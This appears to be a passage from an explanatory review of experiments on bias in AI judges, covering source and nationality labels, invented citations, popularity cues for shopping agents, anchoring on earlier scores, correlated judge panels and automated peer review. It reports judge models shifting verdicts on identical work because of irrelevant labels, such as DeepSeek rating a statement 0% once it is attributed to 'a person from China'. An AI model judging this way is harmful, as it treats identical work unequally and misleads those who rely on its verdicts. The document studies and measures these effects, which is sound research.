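Labels can have much larger effects when they interact with what the text argues. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 statements on each of 24 sensitive topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four models then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements.

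Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt didn't name a source. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the USA, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models. Because the design includes a blind condition, it can show whether a label raises or lowers ratings compared with no label, which an experiment that only swaps labels can't.

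Without a named source, the models' average agreement scores for their own and each other's statements were above 90%. Attributing a statement to a language model or to an unspecified person changed the ratings by less than one point on average. Either label lowered agreement slightly for three of the models and raised it for o3-mini.

Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered all four models' average agreement with them. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points, even though a Chinese company developed it. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points, Grok 2's by 14 and o3-mini's by less than 3. Those topics make up an eighth of the statements but account for roughly half of DeepSeek's overall fall. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics.

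Individual cases were more extreme. DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 scored a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't match the American system.

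In these cases the models openly mentioned the label, and their explanations suggest why it affected their ratings. Germani and Spitale argue that the model takes on the view it expects the named author to hold, then marks the statement down for departing from it. A general dislike of Chinese people is a less likely explanation, because on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people than with unattributed ones. When the prompt falsely named DeepSeek as the author of a statement supporting Taiwan's independence, its rating fell from 50% to 0%.

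Agreeing with a text is different from grading it. A teacher can give a high mark to an essay whose conclusion she rejects. A question about agreement is also more ambiguous, because it may be unclear whose agreement is meant. The effect might shrink if the rubric asked only whether the argument was clear and well supported. The abstract of the *Science Advances* version, which the University of Zurich's *New Publication* announcement reprints, describes the bias as one in the models' "judgment of agreement". Spitale's advice in the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement* release, that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges", goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

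Still, some grading tasks are close to rating agreement. A model that moderates political comments or scores policy essays could easily slip from judging whether an argument is good to judging whether it is what someone like the author should think.

### Borrowed authority and famous models

A prompt can also make an answer seem authoritative without describing its author. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework called CALM to measure twelve biases in six judges. Its authority test added an invented citation to an answer, such as a made-up book with an author and page number. Another test, called compassion-fade, replaced anonymous labels with well-known model names such as GPT-4.

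The study reports a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Some of the verdicts that differ would have changed anyway, so the study also includes two runs of the same judge with nothing changed. The difference between the robustness rate and the share of verdicts that match across those two runs shows roughly how much the added information affects the judge.

Showing the judges model names had a small effect. GPT-4o changed 13.2% of its verdicts when it saw the names and 7.5% on a plain repeat. That was the largest gap among the six judges, and GPT-4-Turbo showed none. Invented citations had more effect on most judges. ChatGPT changed about 34% of its verdicts, compared with 9% on a plain repeat, and GPT-4o changed 21%. Claude-3.5 was less affected, changing about 14%, compared with 9% on a plain repeat.

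Blinding is awkward to apply to an invented citation because the citation is part of the answer and is presented as support for its content. A judge that gives it some credit isn't simply deferring to a name. A judge with web access could check whether a cited book exists. Ye and colleagues found that web addresses swayed the judges less than invented quotations or books did. The judges also openly cited the fake references as a reason for their choice, so in this case their explanations did reveal the problem.

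None of the experiments above shows how a label affects the judge's accuracy. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) could measure this because they used 5,352 pairs of answers from a coding benchmark, each with one verifiably right answer and one wrong one. The tasks covered new programs, repairs to faulty programs, and test cases. In one condition, the prompt described the first answer as following "a standard expert handbook" and the second as unconventional. In another, it attributed the first answer to the well-known model AlphaCode2 and the second to an anonymous system. For two small open models, they ran every pair in both orders, so the favorable label went equally often to the right and the wrong answer.

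Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reacted very strongly to the handbook label. Its accuracy in percent was:

| Task | Right answer gets the label: before → after | Wrong answer gets the label: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| New programs | 61 → 78 | 44 → 24 |
| Repairs | 67 → 83 | 49 → 27 |
| Test cases | 62 → 82 | 38 → 20 |

Mentioning the handbook made the judge choose the labeled answer more often whether or not it was right, so the middle column alone could give the false impression that the label makes the judge better. For new programs, the share of verdicts going to the first answer rose from 58% to 77%. Average accuracy over both orders barely changed, from 52.6% to 51.0%, because the judge was only slightly better than chance to begin with. A label can therefore change nearly a fifth of a judge's verdicts with little effect on its overall accuracy.

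The AlphaCode2 label had a smaller effect on this judge. For new programs, the label raised accuracy by 5 points when it was attached to the right answer and lowered accuracy by about 6 points when it was attached to the wrong one.

Labels had more effect on hard problems. Putting the handbook label on the wrong answer lowered the accuracy of the other open judge, Qwen3-4B, from 96% to 93% on easy repairs and from 55% to 43% on hard ones. Even an ideal judge would rely more on outside information when it can't evaluate the work well, as in the prestige model above. But the handbook label carried no information about which answer was right, so relying on it more for hard repairs only added mistakes.

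Flattering labels didn't always help the answers that carried them. Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but only with the label on the right answer. With the handbook label, its accuracy rose by about 4 to 5 points on new programs and repairs but fell from 77% to 69% on test cases. With the AlphaCode2 label, its accuracy on test cases fell to 63%. Because the GPT model wasn't tested with the label on the wrong answer, we can't tell whether the labels biased it against the labeled answer or made it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on test cases fell whichever answer had the handbook label, which looks more like the second explanation.

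### Reasoning models and newer models

The limited evidence does not suggest that reasoning at length before answering leads models to ignore irrelevant labels. Two of Germani and Spitale's four models were reasoning models. On international relations, the Chinese label had its smallest effect on one of them, o3-mini, and its largest on the other, DeepSeek Reasoner. In its reasoning, DeepSeek sometimes weighed the quality of the argument against the official Chinese position, so the extra thinking let it bring the author's nationality into the decision. Zhao and colleagues' prompt told the judges to write their own solution before comparing the two answers, but the labels still affected their verdicts.

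The tests also used fairly old models. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and several from 2024, leaving aside the GPT model whose version Zhao and colleagues don't specify. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at reading code and checking facts, so labels should affect their verdicts less. The sizes of the shifts above are therefore not good estimates for those models.

Moving to a newer version didn't reliably help within this older group. On the stories, the shift from machine to human rose from 7 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 22 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, while the shift for date fell from 9 points to 4. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which changed the answers' text instead of labels, also found mixed results for model size. It detected 48 biases in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 19 in the largest. But the biases found in the largest raised its error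 rate by about 10 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the smallest, which was already guessing almost at random.

Popov's file-name experiment comes closer to testing current judges. Its typical effects are small compared with most of the shifts in this section, but a file name is also a much weaker hint than a sentence that states who wrote the answer.

### What a shift says about the judge

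If verdicts consistently follow the label while the text and its position stay the same, the label is causing the shift. That is enough to fault the judge if you believe identical work deserves identical verdicts. Someone who mainly wants accurate verdicts needs to know more, because even an ideal judge's verdict can change when the label does.

In the prestige model, for example, the judge that uses prestige correctly still gives unequal scores to identical readings. A swap test can measure the difference in scores but can't show whether it is too large, since that depends on how much the two groups really differ.

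The experiments above remove that difference on purpose. Both answers in each ELI5 pair came from people, so the "machine" label was always false. In the code experiment, the labeled answer was wrong exactly half the time for the judges tested in both orders, so following the label couldn't improve accuracy on average. On a real coding platform, programs from a leading model probably pass more tests than programs from an unknown one, so the same reaction to the model's name might raise accuracy if the judge didn't exaggerate the gap.

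Dates are perhaps the clearest example. An explanation of stomach ulcers written in 1950 probably attributes them to stress and omits the role of bacteria, so a judge that can't check the medicine has a good reason to prefer a newer explanation. Five of the six judges did react more strongly to the date on factual questions than on stories. But swapping dates can't show whether a 30-point shift is too large, too small or about right for answers whose dates are true.

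## Experiments that show popularity, majority opinion or earlier scores

Unlike an author's name, follower counts, star ratings and earlier scores summarize what other people or models thought of a work. A judge that uses them may be learning from those opinions, or it may be counting the same opinion several times. Experiments show how strongly these figures influence a model's judgments, and a few also show whether that influence leads to mistakes.

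### Circulation, followers and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, company or event. The tables differed in only one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which version was right. The model had no way to check, because the subject didn't exist. The sources were also invented, for example a civil registry in a made-up town or a social media user with a random name.

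The study measures a source's pull as

*preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)*

where *P(A)* is the model's probability of answering A instead of B. If a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 62% when A comes from a government office and B from a newspaper, its preference for the government office is 12 points. The subtraction removes any liking for one of the dates as such. Every pair also appeared in both orders.

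Overall, the models favored government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to side with a newspaper that had a circulation of at least 25,000 over one with 5,000 or fewer, and with a user who had at least 1,000 followers over one with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't just favoring larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabeled the circulation figure "Article ID", and the preference disappeared.

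The experiment can't show whether this reaction is wrong, because its questions had no true answers. A newspaper with a large circulation may employ more people to check facts, but a large following is little evidence that someone knows a stranger's date of birth.

The evidence on repetition is clearer. Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting information from a government office and social media users, and varied how often the users' version appeared. When two users supplied identical tables, preferences shifted by about 34 points on average, and every model switched from the government's version to the users'. When one user's table appeared twice, preferences shifted by 30 points and every model again switched. When a single table named both users as its sources, preferences shifted by only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version.

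A second witness adds some evidence however the prompt is laid out, while a repeat of the first witness's statement adds none. The models nearly reversed this, treating the repeat as evidence and the second witness as none. An AI judge could face the same problem if several stages of a system each pass on the same earlier comment, so that the prompt repeats one opinion.

Telling models that simple repetition shouldn't affect their choice weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources. Further training worked better, though only one small model, Gemma-3-4B, received it. That model was trained to answer prompts with a repeated table as it had answered the same prompts without the repetition. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced table from 46 points to about 10, while the model kept nearly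 three quarters of its original preference for government information over unsourced information.

### Claims about what most people think

The bandwagon effect is the tendency to follow a majority because it is a majority. Researchers usually test AI judges for it by adding one sentence to the prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds a statement that 90% of people believe one of the two answers is better.

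*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a bandwagon test on current judges in which the majority always favored the worse answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 15 verdicts in 100 beyond those that would have changed by chance. GPT-4o changed 3, and the newer models weren't consistently better: GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1, Haiku 5.5 changed 3, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 5, and Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 each. Across all twelve biases in the study, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 verdicts in 100, and GPT-4o changed 8.7. The bandwagon effect is now small in this form, but that seems to be because this particular cue is weak more than because newer judges are hard to sway.

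If 90% of people really had read both answers and voted independently, their majority would be strong evidence, even for a good judge. A judge is right to ignore the sentence in the prompt because it includes no information about who voted or how the votes were counted. That wouldn't justify ignoring a documented poll of experts.

### Ratings, reviews and badges in online shops

Experiments with shopping agents provide much more data on popularity. The agent picks a product for a user, much as a pairwise judge picks an answer, and the shop's page shows star ratings, review counts and badges. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 50 pairs of similar products. For 14 of the models, a higher customer rating made a product 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Among 30 people who faced the same choices, the effect was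 5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A follow-up suggested that the agents responded mostly to which product had the higher rating and little to the size of the gap, since larger gaps did not produce correspondingly stronger preferences. This is not a good use of the evidence, because in the prestige model above the correct adjustment is proportional to the gap.

Cherep and colleagues also tested ten lines of text, inserting one at a time under one product's title. Some described popularity, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that more than 50,000 customers had bought it, while others cited experts or offered free shipping. On average, a line made GPT-5 choose that product 13 percentage points more often when the two products had their ordinary ratings and prices, 22 points when ratings were equal, and 53 points when both ratings and prices were equal.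 The best-seller line had the third-largest effect, after an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter and a two-for-one offer.

Weak evidence can reasonably decide a choice when nothing else separates the options. The difference between the models and people is also less dramatic than the 53 points suggest, because the people saw only the products with ordinary ratings and prices. For those products, the lines moved people's choices by 10 points, GPT-5's by 13 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37.

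Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a page of eight products and randomly varied the ratings, review counts and badges. The table gives the new percentage chance that an agent selects a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for reviews are calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
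|---|---|---|---|
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9 | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

The agents penalized products for paid promotion but favored those with the shop's own endorsement. The experimenters assigned the "Overall Pick" badge at random, yet it doubled or quadrupled a product's sales. The same agents sometimes missed a real advantage. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick it in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15%.

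Neither experiment shows that agents should ignore ratings. A shopping agent needs to predict whether the buyer will be satisfied, and the satisfaction of earlier buyers is directly relevant. Popularity is much less useful for judging whether a proof is sound. An operator can also use the prompt to change how much weight an agent gives each factor. In the study by Cherep and colleagues, the inserted lines lost nearly all their effect when the prompt described a user who distrusted expert recommendations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritize price raised the share of cases in which it chose the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%.

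### Citations

Fewer experiments seem to have tested citation counts than ratings or follower counts. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied a related question, how references inside an answer affect the verdict on it. They analyzed which answers researchers and four AI judges chose from 12,249 pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. An answer whose references were one standard deviation more varied was 5 to 7.5 points more likely to be chosen by the AI judges and about 2 points more likely to be chosen by the researchers. Having more references lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 points with the researchers and by 13 points with one AI judge, Skywork.

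The AI judges couldn't open any of the references, so they gave credit for variety without knowing whether the sources supported the text. But the data are observational, so answers with more varied references may be better in ways that the controls for length and content missed.

*Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) provides limited evidence on whether a work's own citation count is informative. It describes a system that predicts which paper a review article cites at a given point. Adding citation counts to the system's ranking generally made its predictions worse, so being widely cited did not help to identify the right paper among those on the same narrow subject. The experiment tested relevance, so it doesn't show whether citation counts predict quality.

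### An earlier score in the prompt

An earlier score is the most direct kind of social metadata, because it is an answer to the same question the new judge faces. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect with 20 fixed texts, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. A model had written them to be competent but not exceptional. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

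The judges worked under three conditions. In the baseline, the prompt contained the task, the text and the rubric. In the framing condition, it also stated that the text was a revision. In the anchored condition, it included that statement along with an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score. The experimenters drew the earlier score at random from 0 to 3.99, so it was always a failing score and unrelated to the text. They made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature, using four temperature settings. Of the 192,000 calls, about 185,000 returned a usable score.

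The table shows how the anchored condition differed from the baseline.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

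Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, with 95% intervals that excluded zero, although the shift for Llama-3.3-70B was too small to matter. The change in acceptance rate depends on both the size of the shift and how many texts score near the cut-off. Gemma's scores barely moved, for example, but its acceptance rate fell by nearly 6 percentage points. Scores fell least for code reviews, by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for each of the other three kinds of text.

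A large number of calls can give a false impression of precision. Repeating a call 100 times measures precisely how a judge treats one text, but not how it would treat a text outside the 20 tested. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore computed their intervals by resampling the texts, and the interval for Claude runs from −0.25 to −1.14.

The experiment also doesn't show that the earlier score caused the whole shift, because the anchored block included the attempt number and the statement about a revision. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full block. Nearly a third of the fall therefore occurred without an earlier score in the prompt. A cleaner test would put an irrelevant number in the same block.

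A judge might reasonably use such a block to mark a draft down slightly, since the prompt presented the score as genuine and, in a real system, a draft that has already failed three times probably is weaker than average. But then the size of the earlier score should matter, because a draft that scored 3.9 came much closer to passing than one that scored 1.0. On the piece of creative writing, the size of the earlier score made no difference to GPT-4.1. Without the block, the model put a probability of 93% on the digit 5 as its score. With the block, it put almost 100% on the digit 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27, which looks more like anchoring in the usual sense.

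Because every earlier score was a failing one, the results also don't show whether a high score would pull verdicts up by as much.

### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues then ran a test that used human labels as ground truth. A company's classifier had sorted 441 marketing messages into three compliance categories, getting 219 right and 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 reviewed both groups, with and without a block that contained an earlier label.

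On the 222 errors, GPT-4.1 found the right label 21.6% of the time without the block and 11.3% of the time when the block contained the original wrong label. Calling the item a revision did no harm here, since GPT-4.1 found the right label 23.0% of the time in that condition. On the other 219 messages, the experimenters supplied a wrong label of their own. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the supplied label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without the block.

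These figures measure only the harm from wrong labels, not any help from correct ones. In normal use, the earlier label would have been right about half the time. By the counts above, GPT-4.1 without the block was right on 215 of the 441 messages, so the old classifier was about as accurate as the new judge. The experiment didn't test how often a correct label would fix a judge's mistake, so it can't show whether including the labels would lower overall accuracy. But the halving of corrections matters most to a company that pays for a second check to catch errors.

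### A warning and step-by-step reasoning

The experimenters tried two remedies in the prompt: a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, and a requirement to analyze each criterion separately before giving a score. They tested both with GPT-4.1 on a single summary and again on the compliance messages.

| GPT-4.1 with | Score on the summary, without → with block | Errors corrected (%) | Accuracy on the other messages (%) |
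|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.25 → 3.82 | 21.6 → 11.3 | 76.3 → 68.5 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 → 3.83 | 36.9 → 22.5 | 68.0 → 62.6 |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 29.7 → 22.5 | 74.4 → 74.4 |

On the summary, neither remedy reduced the shift, and step-by-step analysis increased it by nearly half. With the warning, GPT-4.1 no longer gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher, but it still took off almost half a point whenever the block was present. An auditor who only compared different earlier scores would have concluded that the warning had worked.

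The warning did better on the compliance messages. It removed the average loss of accuracy on messages the classifier had got right, although some loss remained on those it had got wrong. The table also shows why each remedy should be compared with its own results without the block. The step-by-step prompt corrected far more errors than the ordinary prompt even without the block, so correcting twice as many with the block present does not by itself show that the prompt reduces the wrong label's influence. The block still lowered its correction rate by 14 points.

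### Other opinions beside an unchanged answer

In a system of several AI agents, the agents' opinions can also change the answer before the judge sees it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated this effect from the opinions' effect on the judge. A model answered a question, read the views of six named people, and answered again. Judges then rated the final answer from 1 to 5, once with the six views visible and once without. The views were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. The experiment used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks with known answers.

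The views changed the answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the estimated probability that an answer supported the wrong claim averaged 14% with no views, 9% after six correct views and 33% after six wrong ones.

Seeing the six people's views also changed judges' ratings of identical answers, in opposite directions for different judges. Guerra and colleagues summarize each judge's reaction with a coefficient, *γ*, which is positive if seeing the views raises ratings when the six people are right and lowers ratings when they are wrong. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B had a *γ* of +0.64 (on the scale of their statistical model, not in rating points). The value for Qwen2.5-7B was close to zero, and the values for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini were negative.

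*γ* can't measure conformity, because its calculation doesn't include whether the rated answer agrees with the six people. Suppose a perfectly conformist judge adds a point to any answer that agrees with them and subtracts a point from any that doesn't. If 90% of answers agree when the people are right, the judge adds 0.8 points on average. If only 30% agree when the people are wrong, it subtracts 0.4 points on average, and *γ* is positive. If 95% agree when the people are wrong, it adds 0.9 points on average, and *γ* is slightly negative, even though the judge is just as conformist.

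Most answers in the data probably did not accept the wrong claim, so conformity alone should have produced positive values, as it may have for Mistral. One possible explanation for the negative values is contrast, where an ordinary answer looks worse beside six correct ones and better beside six wrong ones. The experiment doesn't test this, but it would mean that some judges react to other opinions without following them.

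The judges were also weak at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the prompt included no one else's views. On average, they scored correct answers 3.91 and wrong answers 2.32. When the prompt included the benchmark's correct answer, those averages became 4.90 and 1.60. The six correct views had contained much the same information as the answer key, but nothing in the prompt showed that those views were correct.

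### How many votes a panel contains

Operators often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. How well this works depends on how far the judges make the same errors. Suppose that *n* judges each have an error with variance *σ²*, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²*. Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of the average:

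*(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)*

A panel of *m* fully independent judges would have a variance of *σ²/m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (*r*) of 0.4 are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2.5 here.

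Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators on each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

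The models answered without seeing one another's verdicts, but their errors were still correlated, presumably because similar training had given them similar tendencies. The correlation was nearly as strong between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Blinding judges to one another's scores therefore doesn't make their errors independent.

The compliance data show the same thing on a smaller scale. The counts above imply that the errors of GPT-4.1 and the original classifier had a correlation of about 0.55 before GPT-4.1 saw any earlier label, so together the two were worth about 1.3 independent votes.

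The formula describes the average of several scores, but a majority vote behaves a little differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a model in which some items are hard for every judge and others easy for every judge. In that model, if nine judges are each right 68% of the time on a two-way choice, their majority vote is right 87% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 71% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

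### What sharing scores adds

A simple extension of the formula gives an idea of whether it matters if judges who are already so correlated see one another's scores. In this version, one judge scores first, and the other eight move their own scores part of the way towards that score. The operator averages all nine.

| How far the others move | Effective votes if errors are independent | Effective votes if *r* = 0.4 |
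|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| A quarter of the way | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Half of the way | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Sharing scores would ruin a panel of independent judges but do less damage to a typical panel of language models. The greater harm may be that disagreement stops being informative. If the eight judges move halfway, the difference between any two scores shrinks by half, so the panel looks more certain while being less accurate. In Kohli's experiment, the judges were right on 91% of the items on which all nine agreed and on 63% of the rest. An operator could therefore send disputed items to a person, but sharing scores would make some of those items look settled.

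### When an earlier score is useful evidence

An earlier score can still be useful. If two judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging their scores reduces the error variance by 30% compared with using one score. If their errors are independent, the reduction is 50%. When the same model scores the same text twice, the correlation is probably close to 1, in which case the earlier score adds almost nothing.

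The right weight for an earlier score also depends on how accurate the earlier judge was. If its errors have twice the variance of the new judge's and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.4, the most accurate weighted average gives the earlier score a weight of 23%. If the correlation is 0.71, that weight falls to zero. A prompt that says only "Prior score: 2.5" doesn't give the judge the variance or the correlation, and GPT-4.1 reacted to the mere presence of a score, which suggests that it wasn't estimating them.

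The operator can estimate both from past cases with known answers, then collect separate verdicts and combine them with suitable weights. This uses the earlier score without letting it affect how the new judge reads the text. For bare numbers about an unchanged text, this seems better than putting them in the prompt.

Unlike scores, reasons can't be combined by averaging. If an earlier judge noted that a program fails when its input is empty, the next judge can run the program and see. The note's value then comes from that check and depends much less on who wrote it. When a draft has been revised, an old score of 2 out of 5 applies only to the earlier version, but an old complaint that a summary omitted the main result gives the new judge something specific to look for.

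## Audits of automated peer review

A reviewer with a whole paper has more text to go on than a judge comparing two short answers. In the prestige model above, a judge that reads the work well needs the author's name less, so label effects might be smaller in paper review. Several teams have tested this by giving models the same paper under different authors. Most still found an effect, though its size varies a lot with the model and the label.

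### Ten papers and 402,500 responses

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected by far the most responses for *Prestige over merit*. They had GPT-4o-mini act as both editor and specialist reviewer for a leading general science journal. As editor, the model scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review (a desk rejection). As reviewer, it gave a separate score, wrote comments and recommended for or against rejection.

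Howell and colleagues used ten recent articles from the journal *PNAS*, and altered the titles and abstracts after finding that the model could name who wrote six of them. They combined 40 invented names with four real universities: Harvard, Stanford, and a less prestigious public university in the same state as each. The model evaluated every paper 50 times for each of the 160 combinations under each of five prompts. Another 500 blinded runs per prompt brought the total to 402,500 responses.

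| Outcome | Author named, compared with blinded | Low prestige, compared with high |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | +1.3% | −1.0% |
| Desk rejections | −0.03 points | +0.02 points (not significant) |
| Reviewer's score | +1.0% | −0.6% |
| Reviewer's rejections | −1.7 points | +0.5 points |

The middle column strictly applies to a white man at Harvard or Stanford, the reference author in the statistical model. Adding the two columns gives the result for a similar author at a low-prestige university. His paper still scored slightly higher than the blinded version, and the reviewer rejected it about 1.2 points less often. So blinding removed a bonus that both groups of universities received, and the bonus was larger for the prestigious ones. An audit that only swapped universities would have missed most of this.

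The 1.7-point figure is quite uncertain despite the 402,500 responses, because it depends on only 500 blinded runs. The reviewer rejected 41 of those (8.2%). At the overall rate of 6.7%, it would have rejected 33 or 34, a difference of about eight rejections. The reported standard error of 0.35 points allows for differences between author names, but all the blinded runs count as a single "author", so it probably understates the uncertainty. By a simple calculation, the standard error of the 8.2% rate is up to 1.2 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

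The comparison between universities has 40,000 runs on each side, but its effect on rejections is also fragile. Low prestige raised rejections by about 0.48 points overall (p = 0.045). This seems to come entirely from the three biology papers, where the increase was 1.6 points (p = 0.062). The effect on the other seven papers was almost exactly zero.

Desk rejections were even less able to show an effect. They occurred only in biology, and the overall rate stayed at 10% whatever the label. This suggests that the editor rejected one paper nearly every time and the other nine almost never, which left little room for a label to change the decision. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on ordinary submissions, since the audited papers had already passed a selective journal's review. That seems plausible, but the audit can't confirm it.

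### Which results survive correction

An audit that compares many groups on many outcomes will probably find some differences by luck. With 65 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. To reduce this risk, Howell and colleagues used the Holm correction. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is above 5% after the correction.

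The prestige penalty in the editor's score remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests in all three fields: 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences. The penalty in the reviewer's score remained significant only in the physical sciences. In biology it was larger but narrowly missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.058. The pooled effect on rejections was not included in any group of tests that was corrected. Correcting for just the audit's five outcomes would raise its p-value to about 0.135, which is not significant.

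The reviewer rejected women slightly more often than men at low-prestige universities and slightly less often at high-prestige ones. Neither gap was statistically significant after correction, but the 1.6-point difference between them was, as was a matching 0.6% difference in the reviewer's scores. A few other penalties for women and Black authors also remained significant, all of them 0.5% or less.

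Even the solid results are small. The editor's average score was 82, so a 1.0% penalty is about 0.8 points on a 100-point scale.

### What the model assumes about careers

Howell and colleagues also looked for a cause by asking another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent five CVs for each combination of name, field and university, 8,000 in all. According to their reported coefficients, the CVs from low-prestige universities listed 63% fewer publications and 74% fewer citations, and the odds of tenure were about 26 times lower. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

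The CVs also contained a large gender gap in tenure, with 55% of the men and 31% of the women tenured, compared with 54% and 41% in national data.

This is decent evidence that such models associate prestige with success, but weaker evidence that the association causes the penalty in reviews. One model wrote the CVs and a different one judged the papers. Women also did much worse than men in the CVs but not noticeably worse in the reviews overall, so a model can have an association that doesn't affect its verdicts.

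### Hard and soft ratings

*Justice in Judgment*, a much larger audit, tested nine models on 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that had accepted half and rejected half. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Tsinghua University, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State University and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Each institution was paired with a man's name and a woman's name.

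The study recorded two kinds of rating. The hard rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model writes down. The soft rating uses the probabilities the model gives to each possible number *r*:

*soft rating = Σ r × P(r)*

If a model gives a paper a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7, the hard rating is 6 and the soft rating is 6.30. If a better-known university raises the chance of a 7 to 32%, the hard rating is still 6 but the soft rating becomes 6.32.

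The table shows how often each group of institutions got the higher rating for the same paper, as a percentage of all comparisons on accepted papers. The rest were ties. The study has no soft ratings for the last two models.

| Model | Hard: strong / weak | Soft: strong / weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 68.6 / 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 56.8 / 27.7 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 |
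| QwQ-32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 49.8 / 29.6 |
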